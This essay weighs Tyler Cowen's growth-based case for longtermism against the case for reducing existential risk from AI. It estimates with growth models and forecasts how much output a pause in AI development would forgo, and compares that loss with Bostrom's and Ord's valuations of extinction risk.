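# Whether the growth case for longtermism favors accelerating AI development

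## The growth argument and the choice AI presents

Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future matter greatly in deciding what to do now, and strong longtermism is the view that they matter most. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill defend the strong version on the premises that a benefit counts the same whenever it comes and that the expected number of future people is vast. Even a 1% chance that civilization lasts another billion years, with 10 billion people in each century, gives an expected 10^15 future people, about 100,000 for every person alive today.

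People who accept both premises still disagree about what to do. Many longtermists give priority to preventing an existential catastrophe, which is human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The economist Tyler Cowen has argued for putting economic growth first. Advanced AI makes it harder to pursue both aims at once. Transformative AI, meaning AI able to change the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did, might bring explosive growth, in which world output grows by about 30% a year or more and doubles in under three years. It might also cause human extinction, which would end growth.

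### Cowen's case for growth

Cowen made his argument in the book *Stubborn Attachments* (2018) and summarized it for Cato Unbound (2019). He starts from an old problem in economics, which is that nearly every policy leaves some people better off and others worse off, and economists have no agreed way to weigh the two groups against each other. Cowen argues that the weighing is easy when the difference in wealth is large, because life in a much richer society is better for virtually everyone, as it is in Denmark today compared with Denmark in 1930. (His notion of wealth is wider than GDP and includes leisure and the state of the environment.) If so, people can endorse the choices that lead to the richer society, namely those that raise the rate of growth and keep it up.

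The argument also depends on giving weight to future benefits. The discount rate determines how much less later benefits count than earlier ones. At a rate r, a benefit t years away counts for 1/(1+r)^t of the same benefit today. *Caring about the Distant Future* (Cowen, 2007) points out that at a rate of zero, the future counts as much as the present. At 5%, a benefit 200 years away counts for about 1/17,000 of the same benefit today. Cowen accepts positive rates for money, such as when a firm evaluates an investment, but favors a rate at or near zero for well-being. In the Conversations with Tyler episode *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments (BONUS)* (2018), he objected that ordinary commercial rates can make a nickel today worth more than the world's survival some centuries from now.

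Small differences in growth rates compound into large differences in income. Suppose two countries both start with an income of $10,000 a head, and one grows at 1% a year while the other grows at 2%. After ten years the second is about 10% richer, which few people would notice. After 200 years, the first country's income per head has grown by a factor of 1.01^200, or 7.3, to $73,000. The second's has grown by a factor of 1.02^200, or 52.5, to $525,000, about seven times as much. Cowen writes that if the United States had grown one percentage point a year more slowly from 1870 to 1990, its standard of living in 1990 would have been that of Mexico.

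The growth argument holds only if gains last. Cowen thinks they mostly do, because societies with good institutions rarely lose ideas once they have them. But he says the weakest point of his book is the possibility that progress reverts to the mean, since temporary improvements would not compound.

He sets two limits on the pursuit of growth. First, he thinks some acts are wrong even if they would raise growth, and he treats human rights as a constraint on policy, though he says little about which rights he means. Second, he wants people to maximize the rate of sustainable growth, which excludes growth that ends in the collapse of civilization.

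How much the extra income is worth depends on utility curvature, written γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Cowen does not use this quantity, but economists who model these questions do. In the standard formula, the utility of consuming an amount c is c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or the logarithm of c when γ equals 1. If the two countries both start with consumption of 1 and γ = 1, two centuries of growth add 2.0 units of utility in the slower country and 4.0 in the faster one, so the extra point of growth doubles the gain. With γ = 2, the gains are 0.86 and 0.98, so the faster country gains about 14% more utility from ending up with seven times the income. No amount of further growth could bring either gain above 1, because the utility from consumption has an upper limit whenever γ is greater than 1.

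Cowen concedes much of this. He writes that a utilitarian has good but modest reasons to want more wealth beyond a threshold of comfort. His own case is pluralist, so he also values the greater creativity, discovery and kinder workplaces of richer societies as goods in their own right. Wealth also keeps people alive, and happiness surveys miss those who died because they lacked a medicine. In an interview, Rob Wiblin of the careers charity 80,000 Hours offered him a stronger defence, that later technology might turn wealth into welfare far more efficiently than anything can today. Cowen doubted that life could become a hundred times better, but he thought it could become twice as good and quite a bit longer.

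### Two conclusions from one argument

The growth argument can be applied to transformative AI in two ways. One supports hurrying, because if a single percentage point of growth matters so much over two centuries, a technology that might add tens of points is the largest growth opportunity in history. The other supports taking care, because extinction would end all later growth, including any that would have come without AI, while delaying AI would lose only part of it.

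Cowen's survival condition does not settle the choice between them. When Wiblin asked why he would raise the growth rate rather than keep it from falling to zero, Cowen answered that a society whose growth goes to zero is "knocked out of the box", and that the aim is to maximize growth and stability together. He did not say how much of one he would trade for the other, because he thought that at most margins they rise together. For example, a poor country is more likely to be conquered, cleaner air makes workers healthier and more productive, and a slow-growing state runs out of money for science, including the science that might one day deflect an asteroid.

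These are reasonable examples, but they all concern ordinary growth. The American economy was growing at 2.7% a year when Cowen gave the interview, and he said this was nowhere near fast enough to derail it. Growth of 30% from a technology that might itself be lethal is well outside that experience. Wiblin raised a closer parallel, the rapid industrialization of the Soviet Union under Stalin, which led to a second nuclear power. Cowen agreed that it should have worried people at the time, but he judged it a large gain on balance because the Soviets stopped the Nazis. He was judging in hindsight, after the Cold War had ended without a nuclear exchange.

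The time horizon matters at least as much. According to Foresight Institute's notes on a Cowen talk, *Stubborn Attachments*, existential risk far outweighs growth on extremely long time scales, and his model suits people who expect a more modest span. He thinks it most likely that an average of 10 billion people will live on Earth for centuries, but not for 50,000 years. He also told Wiblin that if civilization may well end quite soon, growth maximization no longer applies and people must fall back on plain moral rules. Growth therefore comes first only in a middle range, where civilization lasts long enough for compounding to matter but not so long that protecting civilization matters more. Greaves and MacAskill's billion years is far outside that range.

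### What Cowen has said about AI

In 2018 Cowen expected AI to be one of the next general-purpose technologies, followed by a spurt of growth and then another slowdown. He was wary of radical technology in general. When asked about genetically engineering human personality, he said that if civilization is on an acceptable path and an event possibly bigger than nuclear weapons is coming, "probably we should be more worried than cheering".

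Cowen's main essay on AI, *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023), takes the opposite tone. He argues that nobody can predict the medium- or long-term effects of a radical technology, as nobody foresaw those of the printing press. He responds to forecasts of extinction with "radical agnosticism", treating every specific scenario as unlikely. He supports work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, and has funded some of it through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures. But he concludes that "we should take the plunge". Americans have lived for decades with their country's dominance and without radical technological change, and he thinks both conditions are ending, so "ongoing stasis" is no longer an option. He also argues that waiting would hand the lead to China, that there is no prospect of an international agreement, and that AI may help against other existential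 risks.

The best-known reply, *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that total uncertainty about an outcome is no reason to think it will be fine. Cowen's reasoning is a little more careful than this suggests, since he claims only that each particular scenario is improbable. But many different scenarios could end in extinction, and their small probabilities can add up to a large one. His agnosticism should also apply to the benefits, yet he writes that the good will considerably outweigh the bad.

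The claim that stasis is ending anyway has a further problem. Cowen himself says the radical technology ending it is mainly AI. Someone asking whether to slow AI down therefore can't take the speed of that change as given, because it is part of what they are asking about. The claim is stronger for American dominance, which may fade whatever anyone does about AI.

Cowen has mostly kept to this position. In an interview quoted in The Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen*, he said he has never been convinced that AI will rise up and destroy the world. In February 2026 he said in The Long Game's *AI With a Western Soul* (2026) that Western-made AI is arguably the biggest victory for soft power in history. The Free Press' author page, *Tyler Cowen*, lists a March 2026 column of his, subtitled with a warning that America's enemies will not put brakes on AI. Around August, in the same outlet, a friend's question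 about what could stop or significantly slow AI drew the answer "Not much" from Cowen, who added that the technical foundations will remain even if a financial bubble bursts.

He has also challenged people who fear AI to turn their fears into predictions that an investor could use. Yglesias (2026) replied in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* that they already have, and that the predictions are bullish. Someone who expects AI to become enormously powerful, with some chance of killing everyone, buys the same shares as an optimist. If that is right, high share prices are poor evidence that AI is safe.

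According to the description of a 2026 talk, reproduced in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), Cowen thinks human bottlenecks will limit AI's effect to raising growth from about 2% a year to about 2.5%. By his own reasoning, that is still a large gain, because an extra half point sustained for 200 years makes people about 2.7 times as rich as they would otherwise be. But it is far from explosive growth, so a brief wait would lose correspondingly little.

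### Speeding up, pausing, slowing and banning

People who argue about "slowing AI" often conflate policies with very different drawbacks. AI development could be sped up beyond its present pace, paused briefly, slowed for decades, or banned permanently. Someone can oppose a pause without supporting acceleration, because they can favor keeping the present pace.

A simple calculation shows how they differ. Suppose income grows at 1% a year until transformative AI arrives and at 2% afterwards, and that at the present pace of development it arrives in ten years. These numbers are illustrative, and every row assumes that civilization survives.

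| Option | AI arrives | Income after 200 years (today = 1) | Difference from present pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present pace | Year 10 | 47.6 | none |
| Speeding up by five years | Year 5 | 50.0 | +5% |
| Pause of two years | Year 12 | 46.6 | −2% |
| Slowdown costing 30 years | Year 40 | 35.4 | −26% |
| Permanent ban | Never | 7.3 | −85% |

The pause and the slowdown delay AI development without otherwise changing it. Once AI has arrived, the percentage gap they leave stays constant. A ban lowers the growth rate itself, so the gap keeps widening and reaches 98% after 400 years. Cowen's compounding argument concerns permanent differences in the growth rate, so it is a strong argument against a ban but a much weaker one against a pause.

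Current proposals fall between these options or combine them. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed that laboratories slow their most advanced research. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, thought his warning did not go far enough. Amodei's second essay, which Mowshowitz (2026) outlines in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds a "speed limit" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors. But Amodei rejects stopping or pausing as infeasible and undesirable. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by an internationally negotiated slowdown, because he thinks that making the risk very small will take many years. If negotiation fails and China is determined to race,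 he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to it. Even a supporter of speed may want a slower pace for a while, a position that Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, sums up as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI".

Cowen came closest to discussing a permanent ban in 2018, when he imagined that only a "hobbit society" could avoid destruction by nuclear weapons. He objected that nobody knows how to bring such a society about, that trying would require brutal totalitarianism, and that it might hasten the war it was meant to prevent. These are strong objections to giving up a technology forever, but they apply much less to delaying it by two years. His more relevant objection to a delay is that China would not wait.

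## How much growth a pause would forgo

The two-year pause in the table above costs 2% of later income because in that example AI adds only one percentage point to annual growth. If AI raised growth from 3% a year to 30%, the same pause would leave output about 42% lower at each later date, for as long as the fast growth lasted. The cost of a pause therefore depends mostly on how much growth AI will add and when, but also on how much of that growth existing AI systems would produce anyway.

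### How AI could speed up growth

Economists often describe production as a set of tasks, some done by people and others by machines. An economy can use its output to build more machines but not more workers, so it runs short of workers. Automating a task removes the shortage for that task.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones starts from an old, simple model in which income per person grows at g_A/(1 − α), where g_A is the rate at which new ideas raise productivity and α is the share of tasks that machines perform. If ideas raise productivity by 1% a year, income grows at 1.5% a year when machines perform a third of the tasks and at 10% when they perform nine tenths, because each gain in output pays for more machines, which raise output again. Jones points out that the model fits the twentieth century badly, because American income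 per person kept growing at about 2% a year even as machines took over many tasks.

AI could also automate research. In Jones's models, the yearly gain in ideas is research effort multiplied by A^φ, where A is the existing stock of ideas. A positive φ means that past discoveries make new ones easier, and a negative φ means that ideas get harder to find. While people do the research, effort can grow only as fast as the supply of researchers. If machines did all of it, effort would grow with the stock of machines, K, and the yearly gain would be K × A^φ. More ideas would raise output, some of that output would buy more machines, and those machines would produce more ideas. In the models, the growth rate could then rise without limit.

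Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a simulation model from a research group that studies AI trends, adds computing power to this loop. Investment buys chips and data centers and pays for research into better hardware and software. Together these determine "effective compute", or computing power adjusted for better algorithms. The compute used for training determines what share of labor tasks AI can perform, and the compute left for running the trained systems determines the number of digital workers. Their work raises output, and part of the extra output goes back into chips and research.

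GATE includes some friction, such as energy limits and costs that rise when firms expand capital quickly. But it solves for the investments that a benevolent planner would choose, and in its basic version the planner foresees everything. It therefore shows how fast the loop could run, which may be faster than companies and governments would run it. The model also leaves out productivity growth from sources other than AI, which is a drawback when estimating how much growth a pause would forgo, because the estimate depends on how fast the economy would grow without new AI.

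### What holds growth back

Economists call tasks that are both essential and hard to improve "weak links." Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, work out how much they matter. The key quantity is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, no amount of one task can fully replace another. If AI became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of the economy, and nothing else changed, output would rise by a factor of (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

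Software is about 2% of American GDP, so with σ at 0.5, unlimited free software would raise output by about 2%. Jones and Tonetti then suppose that AI becomes infinitely good at all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP. Output rises by about 19% with σ at 0.3, the value they prefer. It rises by 50% with σ at 0.5 and more than triples with σ at 0.75. The small gains depend on σ being low, and economists know much less about σ than about the size of the software industry.

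The historical record supports a low estimate of the growth forgone. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a summary of Jones's work by the managing editor of the journal that published it, repeats his observation that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Despite that increase, growth stayed at about 2% a year over that half-century.

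Research also has weak links. AI might propose a thousand drug candidates in a day, but trials may still have to follow patients for two years. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that computers invert matrices very quickly while people still decide which matrix to invert. The economists whose reasoning appears in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* point out that power plants, data centers and robot factories take years to build. They also expect businesses to adopt AI slowly, since the productivity gains from electrification, cars and personal computers came decades after those technologies spread.

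All these constraints slow growth, but whether they prevent an explosion depends on whether some tasks always need people. Suppose 5% of tasks do. Then by Jones and Tonetti's formula, infinite productivity in the other 95% multiplies output by about 3.6, and growth afterwards falls to the rate at which people themselves improve, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. If machines eventually perform every task, growth explodes. The two economies look almost identical for decades, so we can't tell from present data which one we live in.

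### Forecasts from 2021 to 2026

AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* puts the gap between rival forecasts of American GDP at nearly a quadrillion dollars by 2035, roughly thirty times current GDP.

Economists already disagreed widely about how much AI would raise growth before the latest systems appeared. Tom Davidson wrote about the possibility of explosive growth in 2021. In 2024 Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu put the odds of it by 2100 at about 50%, provided that developers build AI that can broadly replace human labor. In the same year Daron Acemoglu expected AI to add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labor and capital combined. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel expected between 0.5 and 1.3 points. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* explains that Acemoglu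 used the same formula as Aghion and Bunel with different inputs. He judged that most of the tasks AI could then affect were of low value or too hard for it to do reliably, and that judgment has become dated as AI has changed.

In the most detailed recent forecast, Jones and Tonetti estimated how quickly machines have taken over tasks in the United States since 1950, then projected the process forward, assuming that both production and research can be automated. If AI continues the broad historical pattern, in which machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above the old trend. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where machines improve 9.5 points a year faster, growth passes 6% in 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. In that case, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks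 always need people. The numbers are preliminary, and Jones and Tonetti relied on ChatGPT to identify which tasks had been automated in which years, a step they call heroic.

*Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a critique of Jones and Tonetti's work, forecasts at least 30% growth by 2040. It accepts their model but argues that general-purpose robots will match a typical human worker around 2030, after which the remaining weak links will mostly be things like energy. This is consistent with Jones and Tonetti's result that growth explodes once the human weak links are gone. They disagree about when that will happen, and the critic's date assumes that trends in cognitive tests will carry over to physical work, where there is less evidence.

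*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which comes from an institute that belongs to Anthropic, covers only the years to 2030. In its modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth by that year. In its extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work and growth rises to 15% a year. Jones is also an author of the estimate that automating all cognitive work would bring a one-time gain of 19%. The two figures can be consistent, because a gain of that size would push growth into double digits if it arrived within a year or so. High growth in 2030 therefore need not last until 2050, and whether it does matters a good deal for how much growth a delay would forgo.

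People in the AI industry tend to expect faster growth. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) cite Dario Amodei's forecast of 10–15% a year and Leopold Aschenbrenner's of 30% or more. Moll and Imas are economists who believe an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, yet they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest a baseline of 4–5%, about double the usual American rate.

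Survey forecasts are lower still. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with unusually accurate records and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The median forecast in each group was American growth of about 2.5% a year up to 2030. Economists gave a 14% chance to a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Their median forecast for growth in the late 2040s under that scenario was 3.5% a year, with a range from 1% to 7%, while the AI experts' median was 5.3%.

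The 3.5% forecast is hard to reconcile with the rapid scenario, in which AI does these things as cheaply and reliably as people do and robots can assist in any home or factory. Slow adoption could explain modest growth in 2030, but it is a weaker explanation twenty years later, and weak links can't hold growth down much if machines can do nearly everything. The economists may be thinking of regulation, war or people choosing to work less, all of which came up in their comments. They may also be reluctant to forecast something that has never happened in a rich country. In the Karger survey, most of the disagreement about long-run growth came from different views of what very capable AI would do to the economy, and much less came from different views of how capable it will become. Rapid progress in AI since the survey closed will therefore not resolve the disagreement by itself.

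### What AI has added to output so far

American GDP grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, attributes this to AI spending and resilient consumers. Investment in computers and related equipment rose by 37.4%. But imports of chips and other AI goods also surged, and home building shrank as data centers displaced it.

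*The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's main model of the economy to compare the actual United States with a version that never had the data center boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centers and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. Since GDP measures domestic production, and about three quarters of this spending went on imports, the boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Including the rise in the stock market, which makes people feel richer and spend more, brings the figure to about 0.6%.

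These are effects of spending money on AI, whereas the growth models are about what AI lets people produce. Furman leaves that out of his estimate because the signs of it are still "debatable and not large". Federal Reserve staff reached a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026). They found that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and that the recent pickup in productivity probably has causes older than generative AI. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a measure of TFP that adjusts for how hard people and equipment are worked. That measure rose by 0.07% in the year to early 2026, while output per hour rose by about 2.5%.

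Small effects today are weak evidence against large ones later, because every model with a growth explosion also has a long period of small effects before it. But they help estimate how much growth a pause would forgo at first. Furman estimates that if the data center boom ended and the stock market lost its AI gains, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the following year and a quarter point lower in the year after, which is well short of a recession. A pause in training new systems would probably reduce growth by less, since companies would still want data centers to run the systems they have.

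### The cost of a delay

Suppose output grows at a rate g0 until transformative AI arrives and at a higher rate g1 afterwards. A delay of d years replaces d years of growth at g1 with d years at g0. Output at each later date is then lower by the fraction

1 − exp(−(g1 − g0)d).

With growth of 30% against 3%, a one-year delay gives 1 − exp(−0.27), or about 24%. A delay of 90 days costs about 6%. If AI raises growth only from 3% to 3.5%, the year costs about 0.5% and the 90 days about 0.12%. (The formula treats growth as compounding continuously. If 30% means growth from one year to the next, a year's delay costs about 21%.)

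The table applies the formula to the forecasts above. It compares each with growth of 2% to 3%, except the survey forecasts, which it compares with the economists' own central forecast.

| Forecast | Extra growth (points a year) | Cost of 90 days | Cost of 1 year | Cost of 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu in 2024 | 0.07 | 0.02% | 0.07% | 0.14% |
| Economists' rapid scenario, in Karger and colleagues | 1.0 | 0.25% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
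| Midpoint of Moll and Imas's baseline | 2.5 | 0.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| Jones and Tonetti's faster case, in 2040 | 7.6 | 1.9% | 7.3% | 14% |
| Extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues | 13 | 3.2% | 12% | 23% |
| Explosive growth of 30% | 27 | 6.4% | 24% | 42% |

Even the largest of these losses amounts to a delay. In the 30% case, the economy reaches any given level of output about eleven months later than it would have without the pause.

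Growth is also unlikely to jump from one rate to another overnight. If it rises gradually, the output lost at any date depends on how far growth without the pause would have exceeded its starting rate over the previous d years, where d is the length of the pause. Suppose growth would rise linearly from 3% in 2028 to 30% in 2040, and a pause delays the whole rise by two years. Output would be about 4% lower in 2030 and about 39% lower in 2040.

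By the same rule, the gap closes if growth reaches a ceiling. No economy can grow at 30% forever on a finite supply of energy and materials. Suppose the fast growth lasts 20 years and then returns to 3%. An economy that started a year late is 24% behind for most of that time, but its fast growth also ends a year later, and in that extra year it catches up completely. If output stops growing altogether, the late economy still reaches the same maximum. In either case, it never recovers the output it missed before catching up.

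A pause may also delay AI development by less than its own length. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a laboratory that stops its research while its stock of computing power keeps growing. When work resumes, the laboratory has more computing power than before, so it makes up some of the lost time. If computing power doubles every year, a one-year pause delays a milestone that was s years away when the pause began by log₂(1 + 2^(−s)) years. The delay is seven months for a milestone one year away and two months for a milestone three years away. This catch-up requires companies to keep buying chips that they are not allowed to use for training, which they might not do in a long pause.

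### Published estimates of what a pause would cost

Few analyses estimate how much growth a pause would forgo. In *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, Guthmann (2026) complained of not having seen a great one and proposed a sensible way to frame it. The proposal compares a world in which training continues with one in which the best current systems become freely available, teams can go on adapting them with a small fraction of the original computing power, and nobody trains anything stronger. The benefit forgone is the difference between the two.

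The closest thing to an estimate is *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* (2026), by the same blogger who expects 30% growth by 2040. It considers an international agency that imposes drastic limits for two years from the start of 2028. In this scenario, spending on training falls by 90%, though cheaper computing power encourages people to run existing systems more. The blogger predicts interest rates of roughly 7% in 2029 with the pause and 11% without any regulation. Interest rates tend to rise with expected growth, because people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so the difference suggests investors would notice the lost growth. These are one person's predictions, based on a guess about the growth markets would expect. A reader added that investors who leave AI will put their money into their next best investment, so the spending would not simply disappear.

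Economists in the survey also expected that a federal program to accelerate AI, at about $120 billion a year, would add 0.2 percentage points to annual growth by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. If slowing AI down had an effect of similar size, a year of it would reduce output by about 0.2%.

### Whether stopping AI would halt growth

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate labor, thinks such figures understate AI's future effect on growth. He compares a pause today to pausing electricity in 1880. Simple growth models predict that AI able to replace human labor would raise growth tenfold or more. AI would then be the source of nearly all growth, so stopping it would be like stopping all technological progress.

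There is good historical evidence that a permanent stop to automation would have stopped most productivity growth. Jones and Tonetti calculated what would have happened if American businesses had kept improving their machines after 1950 but had never used them for any new task. At least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would have disappeared, or 57% under the assumption least favorable to automation, because most of the gains came from using machines for more tasks.

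But this is evidence about a permanent stop and, like Cowen's compounding argument, it is a much weaker objection to a pause. Suppose electricity had been responsible for all of America's 2% annual growth since 1880. By the formula above, a two-year pause would have left output about 4% lower at each later date. That is a real loss, but technology would still have advanced after the pause.

A critic told Barnett that existing AI would keep spreading during a pause on new AI. If basic AI capabilities stopped at their 2027 level, the critic argued, growth would still rise comfortably above 5% a year as people adapted existing systems to robots and other uses. The Federal Reserve's finding that most firms barely use AI suggests that existing AI could spread much further. Barnett doubted the critic's growth claim because most proposals for a pause would restrict the supply of AI chips, which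 robot developers also need, especially to generate training data by simulation. He accepts that robotics would slow down less than language models.

Neither of them has much data, and the 5% is an individual's guess. But the estimate matters, because g0 in the formula is the rate at which the economy would grow during the pause. If new AI would bring 30% growth and existing AI would bring 5%, the loss from a year's pause is 22% instead of 24%, so the reply barely helps. If new AI would bring only 5.5%, the loss is 0.5%, and existing systems would supply most of the growth that a pause seemed to threaten.

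## What delay costs and what extinction costs over the whole future

A delay reduces output only temporarily if growth eventually reaches a ceiling, whereas extinction is permanent. To compare the two, we need to add up the losses from each over the whole future.

### Bostrom's case for putting safety before speed

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated how many people could be living around other stars if humanity had already settled them. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10^13 stars. Bostrom supposed that an advanced civilization could build a computer around each star that performs 10^42 operations a second. A human brain performs perhaps 10^17, so each star could support 10^25 simulated minds, and the supercluster 10^38. If each of them lived for a century, every century of delay would mean 10^38 fewer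 lives, or about 10^29 fewer a second. For readers who doubt that a simulation could be a person, Bostrom also gave a figure for biological humans. With 10 billion people around each star, the loss is still more than 10^13 lives a second, over a thousand times the present population of the Earth.

Bostrom argues that reducing existential risk matters more than speed, though he grants that these numbers seem to make speed the top priority. People today could realistically change the date of settlement by only years or decades, while a catastrophe that prevented settlement would lose the billions of years that galaxies last. He estimates that cutting existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. He concludes that, for a utilitarian, the instruction to maximize expected welfare simplifies to "Minimize existential risk!"

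The conclusion holds on any view, utilitarian or not, that adds up benefits across people and gives later benefits nearly full weight, including views that value friendship or good character as well as happiness. The view must also be impersonal, meaning that it counts everyone who might ever live. A person-affecting view counts only people who already exist. On that view, Bostrom estimated, extinction would cut about 40 years from each of some six billion lives, which he put in the same range as the harm from poverty and disease. Someone with this view would have to weigh the risk of dying in a catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age before advanced technology arrived. Bostrom returned to this trade-off in a 2026 paper.

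People now often use "astronomical waste", a phrase from the title of Bostrom's paper, to mean the loss from extinction. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Astronomical waste* suggests keeping the phrase for the loss from delay and calling the loss from extinction "astronomical stakes". The distinction matters because, on Bostrom's figures, the two losses differ by a factor of many millions.

### The break-even rule

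Bostrom's comparison follows from a short calculation. Suppose that life after the safe arrival of transformative AI is worth the same amount, v, in every year until civilization ends T years from now. The whole future is then worth v × T. Cutting the risk of extinction by Δp adds Δp × v × T in expectation. Delaying AI by d years, with the end date unchanged, costs at most v × d. The gain and the loss are equal when

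d = Δp × T.

| How long civilization would last (T) | Delay worth accepting to cut extinction risk by one percentage point | Cut in risk that would justify a two-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion years | 10 million years | 2 in a billion |
| 1 million years | 10,000 years | 2 in a million |
| 10,000 years | 100 years | 2 in 10,000 |
| 100 years | 1 year | 2 in 100 |

The rule somewhat understates how long it is worth waiting, because it leaves out the value of people's lives during the delay. If a year before AI is worth half as much as a year after it, each year of delay loses only half of v, and the break-even delay doubles.

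How much delay is justified depends mostly on T, which should be the expected length of the future, not the longest imaginable. Greaves and MacAskill's 1% chance of a billion years gives an expected 10 million years, so reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify about 100,000 years of delay. That is a hundredth of Bostrom's figure but still far longer than any proposed pause. T is much smaller for someone who expects the hazard rate, the probability of existential catastrophe per unit of time, to stay high forever. At a constant 1% a year, civilization would last another 100 years on average. Discounting future welfare at 1% a year has the same effect, since an infinite future then counts for as much as 100 undiscounted years. Someone with either view can accept Bostrom's reasoning and still refuse to wait more than a year for a percentage point of safety.

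### The future as an area under a curve

The rule assumes that the value of a year eventually becomes constant. The philosopher Toby Ord avoids this assumption in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* by drawing a curve, v(t), of how much value humanity produces at each moment. The area under the curve is the value of the whole future. For a utilitarian, the height of the curve is total happiness minus total suffering, but it can also include knowledge, art or equality, so long as each kind of value belongs to a particular time and can be added to the rest.

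Moving all progress forward by δ years slides the curve to the left. Humanity skips the next δ years at roughly the present level, v0. If the end date stays where it was, it also gains δ extra years at whatever level it would have reached by then, vT. The net gain is about

(vT − v0) × δ.

Advancing progress by a year adds the value of one late year minus the value of one early year, whether humanity lasts a million years or a billion. Reducing the risk of extinction raises the chance of getting the whole value of the future. If the chance of survival rises from 80% to 81%, the expected value of the future rises by 1/80, or 1.25%, however long the future is. Ord points out that if humanity would otherwise last a million years at a high plateau, advancing progress by a year is worth about as much as improving the odds of survival by one part in a million. He thinks improving the odds is much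 easier, since moving all of civilization ahead by a year might take about a year's work from everyone alive.

Greaves and MacAskill likewise calculate the benefit of advancing progress as the value of the last period minus the value of the first. They expect that on Earth, with a steady population, welfare would level off within a few thousand years, which makes the benefit modest. It would be far larger if humanity settled the galaxy. If 10^17 people were living at the end of civilization, with lives ten times as good as today's, one more year in that state would be worth over 100,000 times the whole lives of everyone now alive. That would be a strong case for prioritizing speed over most ordinary good causes. The case for prioritizing it over safety would be no stronger than before, because if such a civilization could last a billion years, the extra year would still be a billionth of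 what extinction would destroy.

### If value never stops growing

The advantage of safety disappears if value grows exponentially until a fixed end date. If value grows at 2% a year, arriving a year early makes every later moment, and therefore the whole future, about 2% more valuable. That is more than the 1.25% gained by raising the chance of survival from 80% to 81%, whatever the end date T. An extra year at the end is worth so much because most of the value comes late. At 2% growth, half of it falls in the last 35 years.

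The value of a head start therefore depends on the shape of the curve. Each row of this table assumes that the end date is fixed and that the future is much better than the present.

| How the value of a year changes | Share added to the whole future by arriving one year early | Delay worth one percentage point of risk, if T is a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| Rises quickly, then stays flat | 1/T | 10 million years |
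| Rises by a constant amount each year | 2/T | 5 million years |
| Rises with the cube of time | 4/T | 2.5 million years |
| Grows by 2% a year | 2% | About six months |

Exponential growth in output does not by itself produce the last row. With utility curvature γ = 1 and a population of constant size, steady growth in consumption adds the same amount of utility each year, which gives the second row. With γ above 1, utility per person approaches a limit, which gives the first row. Ord suggests the third row for a civilization that spreads through space at a constant speed, since the volume it occupies grows with the cube of time.

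In a comment on Tremlett's *Summary thread* (2025), Ord said that advancing progress competes with reducing risk only if value itself grows exponentially, which he called unlikely over the very long run. Simple arithmetic supports him. If value grew 2% a year for 10,000 years, a year would then be worth about 10^86 times as much as a year today. The observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms, so each atom would have to hold about a million times the value of present civilization.

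A dissenter on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that value might grow through better arrangements of matter instead of larger amounts of it. The Earth has about 10^50 atoms, and just choosing which to keep and which to remove allows 2^(10^50) arrangements, far too many to try in even 100 billion years. There would therefore always be something new to discover, but later discoveries wouldn't necessarily be exponentially better than earlier ones. The dissenter admits to not knowing how fast value would rise as the arrangements improved.

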